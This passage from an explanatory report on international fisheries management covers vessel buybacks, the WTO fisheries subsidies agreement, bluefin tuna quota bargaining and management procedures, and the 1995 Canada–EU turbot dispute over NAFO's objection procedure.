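Another remedy is the buyback, in which a government pays owners to scrap their boats or surrender their licences. If the fishery stays open to newcomers, other boats soon replace those removed.

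Buybacks can also lead owners who expect them to build boats that the government later pays to remove. Suppose a new boat costs $1 million and has an even chance of good or bad times. In good times it is worth $1.4 million to its owner, and in bad times only the $300,000 he can get for the hull and engine. The average is $850,000, so he doesn't build it. If he expects the government to pay $800,000 for the boat in bad times, the average rises to $1.1 million and he builds it. Owners of old boats have a similar reason to keep them licensed and idle until the next offer.

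A government could avoid this by promising that each buyback will be the last, but owners have little reason to believe the promise when the same lobbying can bring another. It is hard to tell how many owners plan this way, since few would admit it. The OECD classes buybacks as moderate-risk. They seem most useful where the licence is retired with the boat and nobody can get a new one.

### What the WTO agreement prohibits

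If each state subsidises its boats partly because others do, a joint ban should suit them all. The World Trade Organization (WTO), which sets trade rules for 166 members and decides by consensus, opened talks on such a ban in 2001. In June 2022 its members adopted the less contested rules, in an agreement known as Fish One, and left the subsidies that build up fleets to a second agreement, Fish Two. Fish One entered into force on 15 September 2025, when two-thirds of members had accepted it, as the WTO's *Agreement on Fisheries Subsidies* records.

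The *Protocol amending the Marrakesh Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization* (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, 2023) contains three bans on subsidies. The first concerns illegal, unreported and unregulated (IUU) fishing.

| Members may not subsidise | When the ban applies | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Vessels and operators engaged in IUU fishing | After a finding by the coastal state, the flag state or an RFMO | No state has to investigate |
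| Fishing on overfished stocks | Once the coastal state or an RFMO recognises the stock as overfished | Subsidies may continue if they, or other measures, serve to rebuild the stock |
| Fishing on the unregulated high seas | Where neither a coastal state nor an RFMO has authority | Most tuna fishing takes place under an RFMO |

The ban on subsidies for overfished stocks depends on coastal states declaring their own stocks overfished. A declaration exposes the state's subsidies to the ban, so the state has a reason to delay the assessment. For stocks of unknown status, members need only exercise "special care" and "due restraint".

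Other parts of the text narrow the agreement further. It applies only to subsidies that a government reserves for particular firms or industries, so a general tax break on fuel may not be covered. It exempts payments from one government to another for access to fishing grounds. For two years, until September 2027, other members also can't challenge subsidies that developing countries pay for IUU fishing or overfished stocks within their own zones. The Jakarta Post's opinion piece *What the WTO's deal to curb fisheries subsidies means* (2025) concludes that fuel subsidies remain largely untouched. Lee and Reinert (2025), in *The WTO Agreement on Fisheries Subsides*, call the agreement historic but find significant weaknesses in it. Both judgements seem fair. WTO members can now bring a trade dispute over payments that support illegal fishing, but the agreement doesn't stop a government from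 financing a larger legal fleet on a healthy stock.

### Reporting and the members outside

Governments must report what kind of fishing each subsidy supports and, as far as possible, the state of the stock, the size of the fleet, the catch and the names of the vessels that benefit. Every year they must list the vessels they have found to be fishing illegally. Within a year of the agreement taking effect, they also had to describe their fisheries laws and the steps they had taken to apply the bans.

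Reporting has begun slowly. By 29 October 2026, 28 members had sent 78 notifications, according to the WTO's *Members review 34 notifications, share experiences at Fisheries Subsidies Committee* (2026). About 124 members had accepted the agreement by then, and most of them had sent nothing, even if the EU's reports count for all of its states. The committee reviewed lists of illegal vessels from 11 members, including China. *Reeling Towards Termination* (2025), from the South Centre, a think tank of developing countries, warns that the paperwork may burden poorer members while large subsidisers keep their flexibility. A voluntary fund had approved grants of about $5.1 million to help developing countries apply the agreement.

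China accepted Fish One in 2023 (Reuters, *China ratifies WTO deal on fisheries subsidies*). India did not join until 20 July 2026, becoming the 123rd member to do so (Ambey, *India joins WTO fisheries subsidies agreement, becomes 123rd member*). Trade β Blog's *Chair calls for WTO fish subsidy talks to be more concrete, detailed* (2026) reports that 42 members, with almost 20% of the world's sea catch, had still not joined in November 2026. The largest of these is Indonesia, the second-biggest fishing nation.

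### The unfinished second agreement

Under an unusual clause, Fish One ends if members don't adopt comprehensive rules within four years of its entry into force, by 15 September 2029, unless the WTO's General Council decides otherwise. The clause puts the most pressure on states that value the agreement. Indonesia, which never joined, has little to lose if it lapses. Because the WTO works by consensus, a single member could also obstruct an extension.

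Ministers met in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026 and agreed only to keep negotiating, with recommendations due at their next conference in 2028. Mongabay's *Talks to reduce funding for overfishing remain stalled at WTO meeting* (2026) reports that the United States, India and Indonesia were blocking a draft that all other members were ready to adopt. The draft would let a government keep a subsidy if it can show that the stocks its fleet fishes are biologically sustainable.

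India objects that rich countries can prove this more easily because they have paid for surveys and stock assessments. It would rather base exemptions on the subsidy per fisher, which it puts at $35 a year for itself and as much as $79,000 for some developed countries. It also wants a 25-year transition for developing countries. Comparing subsidies per fisher is a reasonable way to judge fairness, but the effect on a stock depends on total fishing, and small payments to a great many fishers can still support too many boats.

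Indonesia argues that the rules would infringe its rights over its exclusive economic zone under the law of the sea. Its fishers also depend heavily on cheap diesel. An Indonesian consultant quoted in SeafoodSource's *WTO talks to recommence as US, Indonesia, India oppose current fish subsidies* estimates that small boats land about 80% of the national catch. A policy brief described in the same article proposes that Indonesia move subsidies from fuel and free nets to selective gear and vessel buybacks. The United States has rejected the draft without detailing its objections, although SeafoodSource reports that it opposes preferential treatment for developing countries.

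China supports the deal and may have to give up little to comply. Its government already wants a smaller domestic fleet, while its distant-water fleet is gaining newer and more capable vessels. Xuefei Shi, a researcher at the Chr. Michelsen Institute in Norway, told SeafoodSource that China could make the required cuts at home and spare the boats it sends abroad. The EU, the other very large subsidiser, isn't blocking the deal either, though India wants the EU, China and the United States to bear much of the burden.

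The Pacific island states are harder to classify. Samoa accepted Fish One in March 2026, and Tonga has filed a notification under it. But the title of PINA's *No WTO deal on fisheries subsidies for Pacific nations, but PANG pleased* (2024) indicates that the Pacific Network on Globalisation, a regional campaign group, welcomed the 2024 ministerial conference's failure to agree on wider rules. The exemption for access payments matters to island governments that sell fishing rights to foreign fleets.

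WTO members held exploratory meetings in the autumn of 2026 and are due to resume proper negotiations in 2027. The chair expects subsidies for distant-water fishing to take up much of that year.

### Is it easier to limit boats than catches?

Boats are easier to check than catches. An inspector can measure a purse seiner's tanks in port, but its catch changes every day and is taken out of sight of land. Subsidies pass through public budgets and leave records, although the missing fuel figures show how much a government can fail to report.

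National capacity limits don't seem any easier to agree on than national quotas. They divide up the same fish, and states with small fleets object to both for the same reason. Peru wanted room for more boats, and India asks why countries that built their fleets with public money should now stop others from doing the same. A cap on the number of boats or tanks also has to be lowered regularly to offset effort creep, and each cut reopens the bargaining over shares.

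The main argument for acting before fishing starts is sunk costs. A limit meets less resistance before the fleet is built, because nobody yet has a boat loan to repay or a job on board to lose. The IATTC and the WTO both took up the problem after the large fleets had been built. By then a freeze favoured the states that already had boats, and a real cut would have put crews out of work. A cap on capacity can still help protect a catch limit by weakening the pressure to raise it, especially on the high seas, where catches are hard to check. It can't replace the catch limit, because crews can get better at fishing and take too many fish even if the fleet stays the same size.

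## Bluefin tuna and quotas set above scientific advice

Owners of surplus boats press for higher catch limits. The International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT), an RFMO with about 50 members, gave in to them for years and set limits for Atlantic bluefin well above what its own scientists advised. The boats caught more than even those limits allowed. At the Commission for the Conservation of Southern Bluefin Tuna (CCSBT), which began in 1994 with only Australia, Japan and New Zealand, the problem was instead that boats from one member concealed part of their catch for years. Both stocks have since grown, and both commissions now calculate their limits with a formula.

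The two species are sold largely in the same market. A bluefin can weigh several hundred kilograms, and Japanese buyers pay high prices for it as sashimi.

### Atlantic bluefin from 2006 to 2010

ICCAT manages Atlantic bluefin as two stocks, a small western one that spawns mainly in the Gulf of Mexico and a much larger eastern one that spawns in the Mediterranean. The eastern fish gather near the surface in late spring, where a purse seiner can surround a whole school. From the mid-1990s, crews increasingly moved the fish alive into floating cages and towed them to farms for fattening. Nobody could weigh a live school, so a quota in tonnes became hard to check.

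The table gives the figures for the eastern stock in tonnes.

| Year | Scientists' advice | Limit adopted | Catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | about 26,000 (advice from 2002) | 32,000 | about 50,000 (estimated) |
| 2007 | 15,000 or less | 29,500 | about 61,000 (estimated) |
| 2008 | 15,000 or less | 28,500 | about 24,000 (reported) |
| 2009 | 8,500 to 15,000 | 22,000 | about 20,000 (reported) |
| 2010 | 8,500 to 15,000 | 13,500 | about 11,000 (reported) |

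ICCAT's scientific committee did not believe the national catch reports for 2006 and 2007, so it estimated the catch from the number of boats and how much each could catch. Its estimate for 2007 is twice the limit and four times the amount scientists had advised. The figures for later years are those governments reported, and the true catch may have been higher, especially in 2008.

The fleet was large enough to make such catches plausible. The environmental group WWF counted 617 purse seiners in the Mediterranean in 2008 and estimated that they could take almost 55,000 tonnes a year. That was nearly double the 2008 catch limit, which also had to cover longliners and fixed coastal traps.

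### How members bargained the total upward

States that fish for mackerel in the Northeast Atlantic have set their own quotas, which add up to more than the recommended total. ICCAT's members agreed on a total for bluefin tuna, but set it above scientific advice.

A hypothetical commission shows why it is tempting to set quotas above scientific advice. Scientists advise a limit of 15,000 tonnes, and five members claim 40%, 30%, 20%, 15% and 10% of it. The claims add up to 115%, so at least one member must accept less than it claimed if the commission keeps to the advised limit. If the commission adopts 17,250 tonnes instead, every member gets the tonnage it claimed, but later catches are smaller.

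ICCAT usually decides by consensus, which adds to the pressure for a larger quota because a dissatisfied member can hold up the deal. Uncertainty in the science also helped those who wanted more fish, since they could always call a cut premature. In 2006 the members accepted that catches had to fall but spread the reduction over four years, from 29,500 tonnes in 2007 to 25,500 in 2010. The scientists had also asked them to close the Mediterranean during the spawning months of May, June and July, but the members did not close it to purse seiners until 1 July, after the boats had taken most of their fish.

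Widespread unreported fishing made restraint less attractive still, since other fleets could catch whatever one government's boats left.

In 2008 three independent experts reviewed the commission's performance and wrote that its members' management of eastern bluefin was widely regarded as "an international disgrace". They found the treaty and the scientific work basically sound and blamed the members for ignoring the scientific advice and not enforcing their own rules. The panel recommended suspending the fishery until members complied. That November, the members instead set a catch limit of 22,000 tonnes for 2009.

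### The southern bluefin that Japan did not declare

The CCSBT had few members and a quota for each of them, yet its catch figures were badly wrong. Australian officials and tuna companies suspected this because Japanese markets seemed to sell more southern bluefin than the total reported catch. Independent experts examined the market records for the commission and presented their findings in 2006.

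Comparing market sales with imports and reported landings can reveal unreported catch. Suppose that Japanese wholesalers sell 12,000 tonnes of tuna in a year and that customs records show imports of 5,000. Japanese boats must have supplied the other 7,000. If they reported landing only 6,000, then 1,000 tonnes went unreported. In practice the calculation is harder, because frozen tuna can sit in storage for more than a year, traders may sell the same fish twice, and some fish never passes through a public market.

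The experts concluded that large undeclared catches had probably gone on since the 1980s. Widely quoted totals range from 100,000 to nearly 180,000 tonnes over two decades, compared with a Japanese quota of about 6,000 tonnes a year. Japan acknowledged a smaller excess in 2005 and disputed the historical estimate. The commission kept the full report confidential, so the range is hard to narrow. Japan in turn questioned how Australia estimated the weight of live fish in its farms, and a parallel review did not settle the question.

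As a penalty, Japan accepted a quota of 3,000 tonnes a year from 2007 to 2011, about half its previous quota. That is a substantial cut by the standards of fisheries commissions, but a cut of that size would take some 30 to 60 years to offset the quoted totals.

The undeclared fish also cast doubt on estimates of the stock's size, which biologists had based partly on how many tuna Japanese longliners caught per thousand hooks. If crews left fish out of their logbooks, that measure was unreliable. The commission had chosen a formula for setting future catch limits in 2005, but after the revelations it had to put the formula aside and start again.

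Since 2010, every southern bluefin has had to carry a numbered tag from death to first sale. A market inspector can check the tag against the catch documents without having been near the boat.

### Quota cuts and the threat of a trade ban

In October 2009 Monaco proposed listing Atlantic bluefin in Appendix I of CITES, the convention on trade in endangered species. A listing there bans international commercial trade. Most of the catch went to Japan, so Mediterranean fleets stood to lose their main market. ICCAT's scientists then advised that the stock had probably fallen below 15% of its unfished size, which was low enough to qualify for the listing.

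A month later ICCAT cut the limit for 2010 from a planned 19,950 tonnes to 13,500, which was, unusually, within the scientific advice. The CITES members rejected the ban in March 2010, by 68 votes to 20 with 30 abstentions. Japan led the opposition, arguing that ICCAT should manage the fish.

The timing suggests that the threat of a ban did much to produce the cut. But the members didn't raise the limit again once the danger had passed. They lowered it to 12,900 tonnes for 2011 and kept it below 14,000 until 2014. By then they had also changed much else about the fishery:

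- Members had to remove a quarter of their excess fishing capacity by 2010 and all of it by 2013.
- The purse seine season shrank from eleven months before 2007 to one month in 2010.
- The minimum size for most of the fishery had already risen from 10 to 30 kilograms in 2007, with exceptions for some small-scale fleets.
- From 2008 a validated document had to accompany the fish from the boat through the farm to the buyer, and importers were to refuse bluefin without one.
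- Observers watched the purse seiners and the transfers into farm cages.

These measures supported one another. A smaller fleet has less need to cheat, and a short season gives inspectors fewer days to cover. But the measures did not end illegal fishing. In 2018 Europol, the EU's police agency, announced 79 arrests in a case involving farms and traders and estimated the illegal trade at 2,500 tonnes a year. That would have been about a tenth of the legal limit, whereas in 2007 the catch above the limit had been larger than the limit.

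### Did the cuts save the eastern stock?

The eastern stock grew faster than most scientists had expected. By 2021 the International Union for Conservation of Nature had moved Atlantic bluefin from "endangered" to "least concern", estimating that the eastern population had grown by at least 22% over four decades while the western one had shrunk by more than half.

The eastern stock's recovery was partly luck, because an unusually large number of young bluefin survived in 2003 and several good years followed. The quota cuts cannot have caused this, since they came later. Low catches do not guarantee many young fish. The western stock had been under tight limits since the early 1980s and still recovered slowly for decades. The comparison between the stocks is imperfect because western bluefin cross the ocean and mix with eastern ones, so overfishing in the east probably killed some of them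 too.

Still, young fish rebuild a stock only if they live long enough to spawn. Eastern bluefin mature at about four years old, when they weigh around 30 kilograms. The fish born in 2003 reached that age in 2007, the year of the 61,000-tonne catch and the higher minimum size. By 2010 the catch had fallen by about 80%. If the fleet had kept fishing at the old rate, many of those fish would have ended up in cages before they had spawned more than once or twice. Good spawning years probably made the recovery fast, but it probably would not have happened without the cuts.

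In 2022 ICCAT's scientists found no sign of overfishing, but they gave no firm estimate of how close the stock was to full recovery, because nobody knows how many young fish it will produce.

The CCSBT's scientists put the spawning stock of southern bluefin at about 5% of its unfished level in 2011, 20% in 2020 and 23% in 2023. Part of the rise comes from better methods, because genetic matching of parents and offspring showed that there were more adults than earlier estimates had implied.

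### How a management procedure works

In 2011 the CCSBT adopted the first management procedure that any tuna commission had put into practice for a whole stock. A management procedure is a tested formula, agreed in advance, that uses survey and catch data to set the next catch limit.

The Commission for the Conservation of Southern Bluefin Tuna (CCSBT) first set its goal, a 70% chance that the spawning stock would reach 20% of its unfished level by 2035.

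Scientists then build a set of computer models of the stock. In one, the fish grow slowly; in another, few young survive; in a third, past catches were larger than reported. Each model fits the available data reasonably well, and nobody has to agree on which one is correct.

Next the scientists write several candidate formulas. A very simple one might be

next limit = current limit × (recent survey result / target survey result)

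with no change larger than 20%. If the limit is 10,000 tonnes and the survey finds 90% of the target, the next limit is 9,000. If it finds 130% of the target, the formula alone would give 13,000, but the cap holds the limit to 12,000.

The computer tests each formula in each model. It generates a survey result with realistic errors, applies the formula, removes the catch, lets the stock grow and repeats the cycle over several decades. After thousands of runs, the commission can compare how much each formula lets the fleets catch, how often it risks a collapse and how abruptly it changes the limit, before choosing a formula.

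After that, scientists feed in new data on a fixed schedule, usually every three years, and the formula gives the catch limit. They also check for conditions the models didn't cover, such as a failed survey or a collapse in the number of young fish. If they find any, the commission may depart from the formula.

The CCSBT's first procedure combined longline catch rates with an aerial survey of young tuna off southern Australia, and limited each change in the total catch limit to 3,000 tonnes. The version adopted in 2019 relies partly on genetic data, which do not depend on fishers reporting their catches honestly. The total limit rose from about 9,400 tonnes in 2011 to 20,647 tonnes a year for 2024 to 2026.

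### Why a formula can be easier to agree on than a number

If ordinary bargaining raises the limit from 15,000 to 20,000 tonnes, a member with a tenth of the quota gets an extra 500 tonnes next year. That gain is certain, and the harm to the stock comes later. A more generous formula for setting the limit also brings extra fish at first, but the simulations show the later cuts alongside the early gains. The member doesn't know whether the next survey will be good or bad, so it can't tell whether a 20% cap on changes would spare its fleet a sudden cut or deny it a sudden increase.

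An agreed formula also makes departures easy to notice. A minister under pressure from boat owners can point to a rule that all members accepted, and a delegation that wants to catch more has to justify breaking it.

The argument has limits. Because a formula may last for years, it is worth more than any single quota, and governments may fight over it for longer. They can also see roughly whom it will favour. The stock of Pacific bluefin, a third species, had fallen to about 2% of its unfished level around 2010 and has since passed its 20% rebuilding target. When Japan proposed a formula for it in July 2026, Mexico objected that countries in the western Pacific might get to catch more than originally expected (Fishnews, *Страны — добытчики тунца пришли к компромиссу*, 2026).

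South Korea then demanded a larger share. Under the compromise of 20 November, the yearly quotas for large fish rise by 25% for both Japan and Taiwan, to 10,526 and 3,684 tonnes. South Korea's rises by 76%, from 501 to 880 tonnes, because it also receives part of the quota left unused in 2025. Quotas for small fish fall by about 6% for Japan and South Korea. The Western and Central Pacific Fisheries Commission (WCPFC) adopted the interim procedure at its session in Vanuatu in early December. The procedure matches one the IATTC adopted in September, so both sides of the Pacific will use the same formula from January 2027, according to Islands Business' *Pacific tuna bodies lock in unified bluefin management rules* (2026).

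A formula for the total quota doesn't determine how countries divide it. It may still make bargaining easier, because delegates can no longer settle disputes over shares by raising the total above what scientists recommended.

### Limits under the new procedures

In 2022, ICCAT adopted a procedure for setting Atlantic bluefin catch limits. It uses ten sets of survey and catch-rate data and covers the eastern and western stocks together, since they mix. The members asked for at least a 60% chance that each stock would be in good condition and no more than a 15% chance that it would fall below a danger level. The first run gave an eastern limit of 40,570 tonnes a year for 2023 to 2025. The second raised it by 19%, to 48,403 tonnes a year for 2026 to 2028 (Baird Maritime, *Norway increases Atlantic bluefin tuna fishing quota for 2026*). Norway also negotiated a larger share of the total.

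At the same meeting, in November 2025, the United States gained 231 tonnes of bluefin quota, a 17% increase. The Log's *U.S. Wins Historic Bluefin Tuna Quota Increase at ICCAT Meeting* (2025) reports that the deal needed the consent of all 55 members. It also reports that they agreed to discuss how the eastern and western fish mix, and that discussion could reopen negotiation over the balance between the two limits. ICCAT also adopted a procedure for western skipjack and finished one for North Atlantic swordfish.

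In November 2026 the members left the bluefin total unchanged, in line with the procedure. They raised the limit for northern albacore from 47,251 tonnes to 50,000, the maximum under its management plan, according to Orain's *Eusko Jaurlaritzak positibotzat jo du ICCATek adostutako hegaluzearen eta atun mojaren kuoten* (2026). The bigeye limit rose by 16%, to 85,000 tonnes. Europa Press' *España mejora opciones de Pesca en el Atlántico con alzas de capturas* reports that the EU's bigeye quota rose by only 13%, so other members' combined share of the total grew.

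Nearly all of these decisions let fleets catch more. The southern bluefin limit has also risen or stayed level since 2011. Following a formula is easy when it raises the limit, and neither bluefin commission has yet had to accept a large cut from one. The Indian Ocean Tuna Commission may have to do so sooner. In May 2026 it set a yellowfin limit of 436,867 tonnes for each of the next two years, 11% below current catches, and its scientists are still working on a procedure, according to an industry account in Baird Maritime's *Europeche*.

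A formula does not prevent undeclared catches either. Before ICCAT's 2026 meeting, the campaign groups Oceana, The Pew Charitable Trusts and WWF complained in *Call for the ICCAT to support stronger transparency and anti-IUU measures* (2026) that the commission still had no scheme for boarding and inspecting ships on the high seas. Members were also about to miss their deadline for a plan to extend electronic catch documents to other species, starting with bigeye and swordfish.

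### Albacore and bigeye in the western Pacific

The WCPFC, which manages the world's largest tuna fisheries, adopted a procedure for skipjack in 2022 and, after years of deadlock, one for South Pacific albacore in December 2025. The first run of the albacore procedure gave a limit of 56,096 tonnes a year for 2027 to 2029. The limit covers longline and troll boats south of 10 degrees South, except in the waters of Tokelau and Tuvalu.

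Dividing the limit has proved harder. Coastal states want quotas attached to national waters and the high seas, but a workshop in October concluded that some limits would probably have to go to flag states as well. Participants did not agree on percentages. PINA's *Pacific albacore catch limit set at 56,096 tonnes, but allocation unresolved* (2026) reports that talks were continuing on 3 December, two days before the session was due to end. No government will know how much its own boats may catch until members adopt rules to implement the limit.

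On the same day, Pacific island governments were still pressing the commission to adopt a procedure for bigeye as well. *WCPFC23 to decide bigeye Tuna catch limits and Fishing rules* (Ligaiula, 2026) describes a design in which one formula would set catch limits for longliners and another would set the number of months in which purse seiners may not use fish aggregating devices, floating objects that attract tuna, including young bigeye. The commission had to choose a target for the stock and decide which fisheries the formulas would cover, how far the limits could move from one period to the next, and when members could still negotiate the limits themselves.

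## The 1995 turbot dispute and the right to object

A commission that votes by majority can set a catch limit without raising it to satisfy every member, but it needs a rule for the members who lose the vote. The Northwest Atlantic Fisheries Organization (NAFO), the RFMO for most fish beyond Canada's 200-mile zone, let those members exempt themselves from the limit. In 1995 the European Union (EU) used this right to claim five times its quota of turbot, and Canada responded by seizing a Spanish trawler on the high seas.

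The shape of the seabed off Newfoundland made a fishing dispute likely. The shallow Grand Banks extend past Canada's 200-mile line in two places, the Nose and the Tail. Cod, flatfish and other groundfish, which live near the bottom, cross that line, so a fleet outside it can deplete a stock that Canada is protecting inside. Parsons and Beckett, in *The NAFO Model of International Collaborative Research, Management and Cooperation*, count six such stocks on the Grand Banks.

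### How a member could object

NAFO began work in 1979. Under its original convention, a catch limit became binding in four steps:

1. The Fisheries Commission, where each member had one vote, adopted the limit and the national quotas.
2. The secretariat notified the members, who had 60 days to object. If nobody did, the measure bound them all.
3. An objection opened a further 40 days in which other members could object too.
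4. The measure then bound everyone except the objectors. If a majority had objected, it bound nobody unless some members chose to apply it among themselves.

NAFO's records contain an early example of a member using the right to object. In June 1979 the commission proposed measures for several stocks, and on 9 August the European Economic Community objected to the one for redfish on the Flemish Cap, a bank east of the Nose. The other measures took effect on 14 August. The redfish measure took effect on 19 September for every member except the Community.

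An objector did not have to give reasons or offer a limit of its own. Governments wanted this freedom because a majority of rival members could otherwise vote to reduce a government's legal catch without its consent. Without the right to object, some governments would have stayed out of NAFO, and others would have demanded that every decision be unanimous, which would have given each member a veto. The right to object avoided both problems, but it let an objector profit legally from the restraint of the members that remained bound.

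### The European objections from 1985

For six years members rarely objected. In 1982 the European Commission saw no reason for the Community to object to that year's catch limits. Then Spain and Portugal prepared to join the Community, which they did in January 1986. Spain had a large distant-water fleet, and its terms of entry restricted that fleet's access to Community waters for at least ten years. In *Canada, the European Union and Regional Fisheries Management in the North Atlantic*, Franckx, Van den Bossche and VanderZwaag conclude that the Community exported its new members' overcapacity to the waters off Canada.

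The Community objected 48 times from 1985 to 1991, according to the Government of Canada's *Contre-mémoire du Canada* (1996), a pleading before the International Court of Justice. It replaced NAFO's quotas with its own, for example in a Council of the European Communities regulation that set limits for its vessels in 1986. The table compares, in tonnes, the quotas NAFO had given the Community with the catches it reported. The seven-year totals come from *Straddling Fish Stocks in the Northwest Atlantic* (2003), a report by Canada's Standing Senate Committee on Fisheries and Oceans.

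| Stock and period | Community's NAFO quota | Community's reported catch |
|---|---|---|
| Cod, southern Grand Banks, 1986 | 12,345 | 30,285 |
| Redfish, eastern Grand Banks, 1986 | 0 | 23,388 |
| All groundfish, 1984–90 | 214,000 | over 800,000 |

The Community alone took 92% of the 1986 limit for southern Grand Banks cod, which was 33,000 tonnes for all members together. Canada had an interest in publicising such figures, but the Community itself declared the catches. Canada's own estimate for 1984–90 exceeded 900,000 tonnes.

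NAFO passed resolutions in 1988 and 1989 asking members not to overuse objections, but they had no effect. The Community accepted the new limits in September 1992, by which time all members could see that the stocks were badly depleted. By 1994 the limit for southern Grand Banks cod had fallen to zero.

### Who destroyed the northern cod?

Northern cod, which live off Labrador and eastern Newfoundland, were once the largest groundfish stock in the region. They supported catches of about 250,000 tonnes a year for a century. Then factory trawlers arrived, and the catch peaked at about 800,000 tonnes in 1968. Foreign fleets took about 80% of that year's catch on the Grand Banks, according to Heritage Newfoundland and Labrador's *Cod Moratorium*.

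After Canada declared its 200-mile zone in 1977, the responsibility shifted to Canada. On average only 3 to 5% of the stock was outside the zone, and Canada set the limit for all of it. *The Northern Cod Crisis* (Emery 1992), a background paper for Canada's parliament, reports that Canadian boats took 76% of the total catch in 1986 and 90% in 1988. In 1991 they landed about 120,000 tonnes, and Canada estimated from surveillance that foreign boats caught 48,900 tonnes. Foreign boats took up to 29% of the catch in these years, from the small part of the stock they could reach. The European Community reported about 40% less than Canada thought its vessels had caught.

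Canada nearly doubled its catch limit, from 135,000 tonnes in 1978 to 266,000 in 1984, and kept it there through 1988. Officials meant to take about 16% of the catchable stock each year, but they had overestimated the stock. In January 1989 government scientists said the limit should fall to 125,000 tonnes. The fisheries minister set it at 235,000 to "minimize job losses". The next year an independent panel under Leslie Harris called for an immediate reduction in fishing. The government accepted the panel's principles but refused to cut the 1990 limit further.

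By 1992 the spawning stock had shrunk to between 72,000 and 110,000 tonnes, from about 400,000 four years earlier. The minister, John Crosbie, closed the fishery that July. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Cod Moratorium of 1992* describes the closure as the country's largest layoff. The government at first blamed the environment, but Schrank and Roy, writing twenty years later, note that even then nobody could avoid the idea of overfishing.

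European fleets made the collapse worse, and the objection procedure allowed them to ignore the moratorium that NAFO imposed outside the zone in 1986. But Canada controlled most of the stock and let its own boats take far more than its scientists advised. The Community also had a reasonable complaint, since Canada was asking it to stop fishing a stock that Canadians were still fishing. Once Canada closed its fishery, the Community agreed not to fish northern cod in 1993.

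### The seizure of the Estai

Turbot, also called Greenland halibut, is a slow-growing, deep-water flatfish. By 1994 it was the only large groundfish stock in the area still worth fishing. Until 1989, almost the entire catch came from Canadian waters. The Spanish fleet caught 13 tonnes that year and more than 40,000 in 1994. Over the same years, Canada cut its catch limit from 100,000 tonnes to 6,500 in the part of the area it managed alone, but it could do nothing about fishing outside it.

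At Canada's request, NAFO set its first turbot limit, 27,000 tonnes for 1995. At a meeting in Brussels on 1 February, its members voted to give Canada 60.37% of the limit (16,300 tonnes) and the EU 12.59% (3,400 tonnes), with most of the rest going to Russia and Japan. This division favoured Canada, the coastal state with a long record in the fishery, over the EU, whose fleet had taken most of the recent catch. On 3 March the EU objected and set its own quota at 69% of the limit, or about 18,600 tonnes. If the EU had caught that amount and the other members had caught their full quotas, the total would have been about 42,200 tonnes, 56% above the limit.

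Canada had prepared for such a case. In May 1994 its parliament had passed Bill C-29, which let officers arrest foreign vessels outside the zone for breaking Canadian conservation rules. On the day the government introduced the bill, it also withdrew disputes over such enforcement from the International Court's jurisdiction. It first applied the law to stateless ships and ships under flags of convenience. On 3 March 1995, the day of the EU's objection, it extended the law to Spanish and Portuguese vessels.

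The Spanish trawlers stopped fishing when they heard of the change. They resumed on 8 March, after their government told the owners they could fish up to the EU's own quota. The next day Canadian officers fired warning shots, boarded the trawler *Estai*, arrested its captain and took the ship to St. John's. Canada released the captain on bail of C$8,000 and the ship on a bond of C$500,000.

### What the settlement contained

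Canada and the EU reached an agreement in April. Canada removed Spain and Portugal from its list, dropped the charges, refunded the bail with interest and returned the confiscated fish. The EU received about 19% of the turbot limit, which was one and a half times what NAFO had voted to give it but little more than a quarter of what it had claimed.

Both sides also agreed to put an independent observer on every vessel fishing in NAFO's area and satellite tracking on about a third of them. Canada wanted observers because it did not believe the catch reports. Its inspectors had issued 49 citations to EU vessels in 1994, up from 26 the year before, many for misreported catches. Under NAFO's rules any member could inspect another's vessels, but only the flag state could punish violations, and nobody systematically checked whether it had.

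The lawsuits lasted much longer than the dispute. Spain asked the International Court to declare the seizure illegal. In December 1998 the judges ruled by twelve votes to five that they had no jurisdiction, according to the International Court of Justice's *Court declares that it has no jurisdiction to adjudicate upon the dispute* (1998). Because of Canada's exclusion, the court never decided whether the seizure was lawful. The ship's owners won damages in a Canadian court, then lost them on appeal in 2007. Other fishing companies sued the EU for accepting the smaller quota. A European court ruled that good relations with Canada were a legitimate aim and that companies could not count on keeping a given quota.

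### Compliance and stocks after 1995

The wholesale objections did not return. The Senate committee doubted that this reflected a change in attitude, because there were too few fish left to argue over. It also reported in 2003 that violations had increased substantially since 1995 and that flag states were failing to follow up on them.

A witness later told Canadian MPs, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that serious infringements had fallen from thirteen in 2005 to none in 2008. NAFO then reopened two fisheries, for cod on the Flemish Cap and redfish on the Grand Banks, after a decade or more of closure. These improvements came too long after the seizure to be strong evidence that it worked. The turbot did poorly, and in 2003 NAFO had to adopt a fifteen-year plan to rebuild the stock. Canada did not end the northern cod moratorium until 2024.

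### Objections that need a reason

The settlement did not change the right to object. In 1997 a NAFO working group discussed whether outside adjudicators should review objections, and some delegates worried about moving decisions "from the political arena to lawyers". Members agreed on a reform in 2007, and it took effect in 2017. A member that objects must now explain why and state what it will do instead, and a panel can review the case. A Canadian official predicted in 2009 that objections would become the exception (also on openparliament.ca). A sceptic replied that the reform still allowed them, through a procedure that could take about four years.

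The South Pacific Regional Fisheries Management Organisation, whose convention took effect in 2012, has the most used procedure. A member may object only if a measure unjustifiably discriminates against it or conflicts with the convention or the law of the sea. The objecting member must adopt an alternative measure with an equivalent effect, and a panel then reviews the objection and the alternative. FERU, a fisheries research unit at the University of British Columbia, calls this a "ring-fenced" procedure.

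Three panels have reviewed objections, all about jack mackerel. Russia objected on 19 April 2013 to a measure that gave it no quota, and the panel issued its findings on 5 July (Permanent Court of Arbitration, *Review Panel issues ruling in first ever proceedings*, 2013). The panel agreed that the measure discriminated against Russia, but rejected the quota Russia had set for itself and recommended a substitute that kept the catch within the agreed total. In 2018 Ecuador objected to its share for the next four years and lost. Russia objected again in 2023, and a third panel reported five days after the hearing.

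A ruling eleven weeks after an objection can still affect that year's fishing, whereas the International Court took more than three and a half years to decline Spain's case. The panels cannot force a state to comply, but they make objecting harder, because a government that simply wants more fish has to find a legal argument and defend it before outsiders. Few older commissions had anything similar when the South Pacific body began, and objections have continued elsewhere, including Russia's in 2026 over Northeast Atlantic mackerel.

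### Did force work?

Force probably worked on the turbot quota. Canada's prime minister and the president of the European Commission had spoken by telephone before the seizure without settling anything, and within weeks of the seizure the EU gave up its claim to 69% of the quota, though Canada had to concede a larger EU share than NAFO had approved. It is harder to credit force with ending the objections, because the Community had already accepted NAFO's decisions from 1992 to 1994.

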